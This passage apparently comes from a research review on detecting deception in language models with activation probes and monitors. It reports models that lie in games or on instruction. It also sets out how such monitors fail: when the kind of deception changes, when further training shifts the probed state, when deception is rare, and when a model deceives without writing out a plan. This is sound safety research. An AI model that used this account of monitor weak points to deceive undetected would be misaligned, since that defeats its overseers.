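| A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for general use averaged only 0.721. The scores in the last column are optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows the kind of deception beforehand can get much of the gain from choosing a probe for each dataset, but auditors often won't know the kind in advance.

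Probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of ten cases. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive examples, but such a probe can use any difference between the examples, including differences in wording.

A probe or feature can also respond to deception as a topic. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which a hidden leader gains by lying about its side. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while a Gemma 2 model lied. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting more than 100 features related to deception did not stop the lies, although turning down a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, but they are what one would expect if the labels describe texts about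 deception rather than acts of deception.

Role-play also makes dishonesty harder to judge. In one honesty benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a guard who has to reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which it snaps to attention and declares the facility secure. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real.

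They also consider detecting statements that the model believes to be false, which requires no label for intention. They argue that detecting all such statements would catch every case of strategic deception. This claim seems too strong, since a partial truth can mislead without containing a false statement.

### Counting the disagreements of one model

Villuri and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B on 1,200 logic items shows how much an auditor could learn from a good probe. The model answered 82 items wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). Across all the items, the probe was right on 1,140 (95.0%). The other counts follow by subtraction if both percentages come from the same cutoff, which Villuri and colleagues imply but do not state.

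| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1,088 | 30 | 1,118 |
| Answer wrong | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

The probe and the answer disagree on 82 items, which by coincidence is also the number of wrong answers. The probe is right in 63% of these disagreements, with a 95% interval of roughly 53 to 74% if the items are independent. Always siding with the probe would correct 52 answers but make 30 correct answers wrong, so a disagreement is a good reason to check an answer but not to replace it.

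When the probe and the model's answer agree, they are right 97.3% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the answer alone. The improvement would be larger if their errors were unrelated, because both would then be wrong on about four items (82 × 60 / 1,200) instead of 30. Agreement between a model and a probe on its own activations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

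None of the 82 disagreements is evidence of lying. The model had no apparent reason to mislead anyone about these proofs, and nothing indicates that it accepted the probe's reading as true and deliberately answered otherwise. Treating every disagreement as a lie would also mean counting 30 correct answers as lies.

Villuri and colleagues don't report how many of the 52 items the margin would also get right. In forced choice, a fitted threshold gained this model a net of only about five correct answers, so a misplaced threshold probably explains few of its errors. The 0.6B model always answered YES, so every NO from the probe is a disagreement. The probe's accuracy of 89.8% implies between about 480 and 720 of these. An auditor who only counted disagreements would find the smaller model far more suspicious, although its problem is mostly a misplaced threshold.

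### What each pattern allows

| Pattern | What an auditor may conclude | Test that would strengthen the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and answer agree | The feature is decodable, and the answers follow it on these items | Swap the probed state between inputs and check whether the answer follows |
| They disagree, and the margin, with a threshold fitted on other items, sides with the probe | The verdict reached the output scores but not the answer | Ask again in other words and formats, fitting a new threshold for each |
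| They disagree, and only the probe shows the verdict | The activations contain information that the margin lacks, or the probe has learned a cue from the text | Compare with a classifier that sees only the text and with a probe that lacks the premises, then intervene |
| An intervention confirms use | The answer depends on this state for the inputs tested | Test for coherence and uniformity, and compare with random directions and arbitrary labels |
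| The probe finds nothing | This kind of probe failed at these layers and tokens | Show that the procedure finds a comparable feature known to be present, then try other probes and positions |

In the second pattern, the auditor doesn't need the activations. Only the third pattern, in which the probe outperforms the model's output scores, gives internal access a clear advantage. It is also the easiest to produce by accident, because only the probe was trained on the task. If the probe still outperforms the output scores after the text-only controls, the auditor can say that the model encodes more information than those scores reveal. Showing that the model uses the extra information would require an intervention.

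On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, showing that a model uses a probed representation is not enough to establish that the representation is a belief, but it can support attributing a false belief to the model. In Yang and Jia's retraction experiments, for example, the probes predicted which answers the model would retract better than they predicted which answers were correct. If a model makes mistakes, a probe that always matched the facts could not be tracking the model's beliefs. Researchers should therefore test a probe's accuracy on questions the model clearly knows, and use the model's behavior on other questions to separate belief from truth.

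No row of the table lets an auditor infer an intention from a probe reading alone. The auditor would also need evidence of what the model is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the model's situation, for example so that the person it might be deceiving already knows the truth, and checking whether its behavior changes as it would if the model had the supposed goal.

### Monitoring without explanation

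A monitor only has to flag deceptive responses, so it may be able to rely on a state that merely accompanies deception, as long as the two keep occurring together. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogation, which can exploit the stress people tend to feel when they lie, although lying doesn't require stress. They suggest that a developer could use a detector "with any signal at all" during safety evaluations or after release to decide what to investigate.

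The counts for the 4B model strongly support this. Someone who checked only the 82 disagreements, 7% of the answers, would find 52 of the 82 errors, compared with about six from checking 82 answers at random. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the model uses what the probe reads.

A probe used as an alarm works only while the correlation it relies on holds. Natarajan and colleagues show that the correlation can fail when the kind of deception changes, and that the readings of probes trained only on truthful conversations can even reverse when the model starts to deceive. Further training of the model is another risk, especially if its answers don't depend on the probed state. Training can then change that state without making the model worse at its task, and the alarm may stop working without any visible change in behavior. Training is less likely to remove a state that the answers depend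 on, though the model might come to rely on another one.

Rare deception is difficult to monitor even if the correlation holds. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has a corrected detection rate of 73.2% at 1% false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses will produce about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 7% of the alarms will be real. An alarm may therefore be enough to justify a second check, but not an accusation.

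Deception may also have no common internal sign. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no feature for "discovered attack" and may find each one by searching through possible moves. A model could similarly deceive in predictable ways without those deceptions sharing an internal cause.

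It is hard to check whether a monitor works after release, because the check requires deceptive responses that someone has identified by other means. Some can be identified from a model's written reasoning, when it includes a plan to deceive. But a probe that does well on those responses may be detecting the written plan, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing one down. Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before they take costly steps based on its output, such as pausing a deployment. They judged in late 2025 that researchers did not yet have the labeled examples to provide that evidence.
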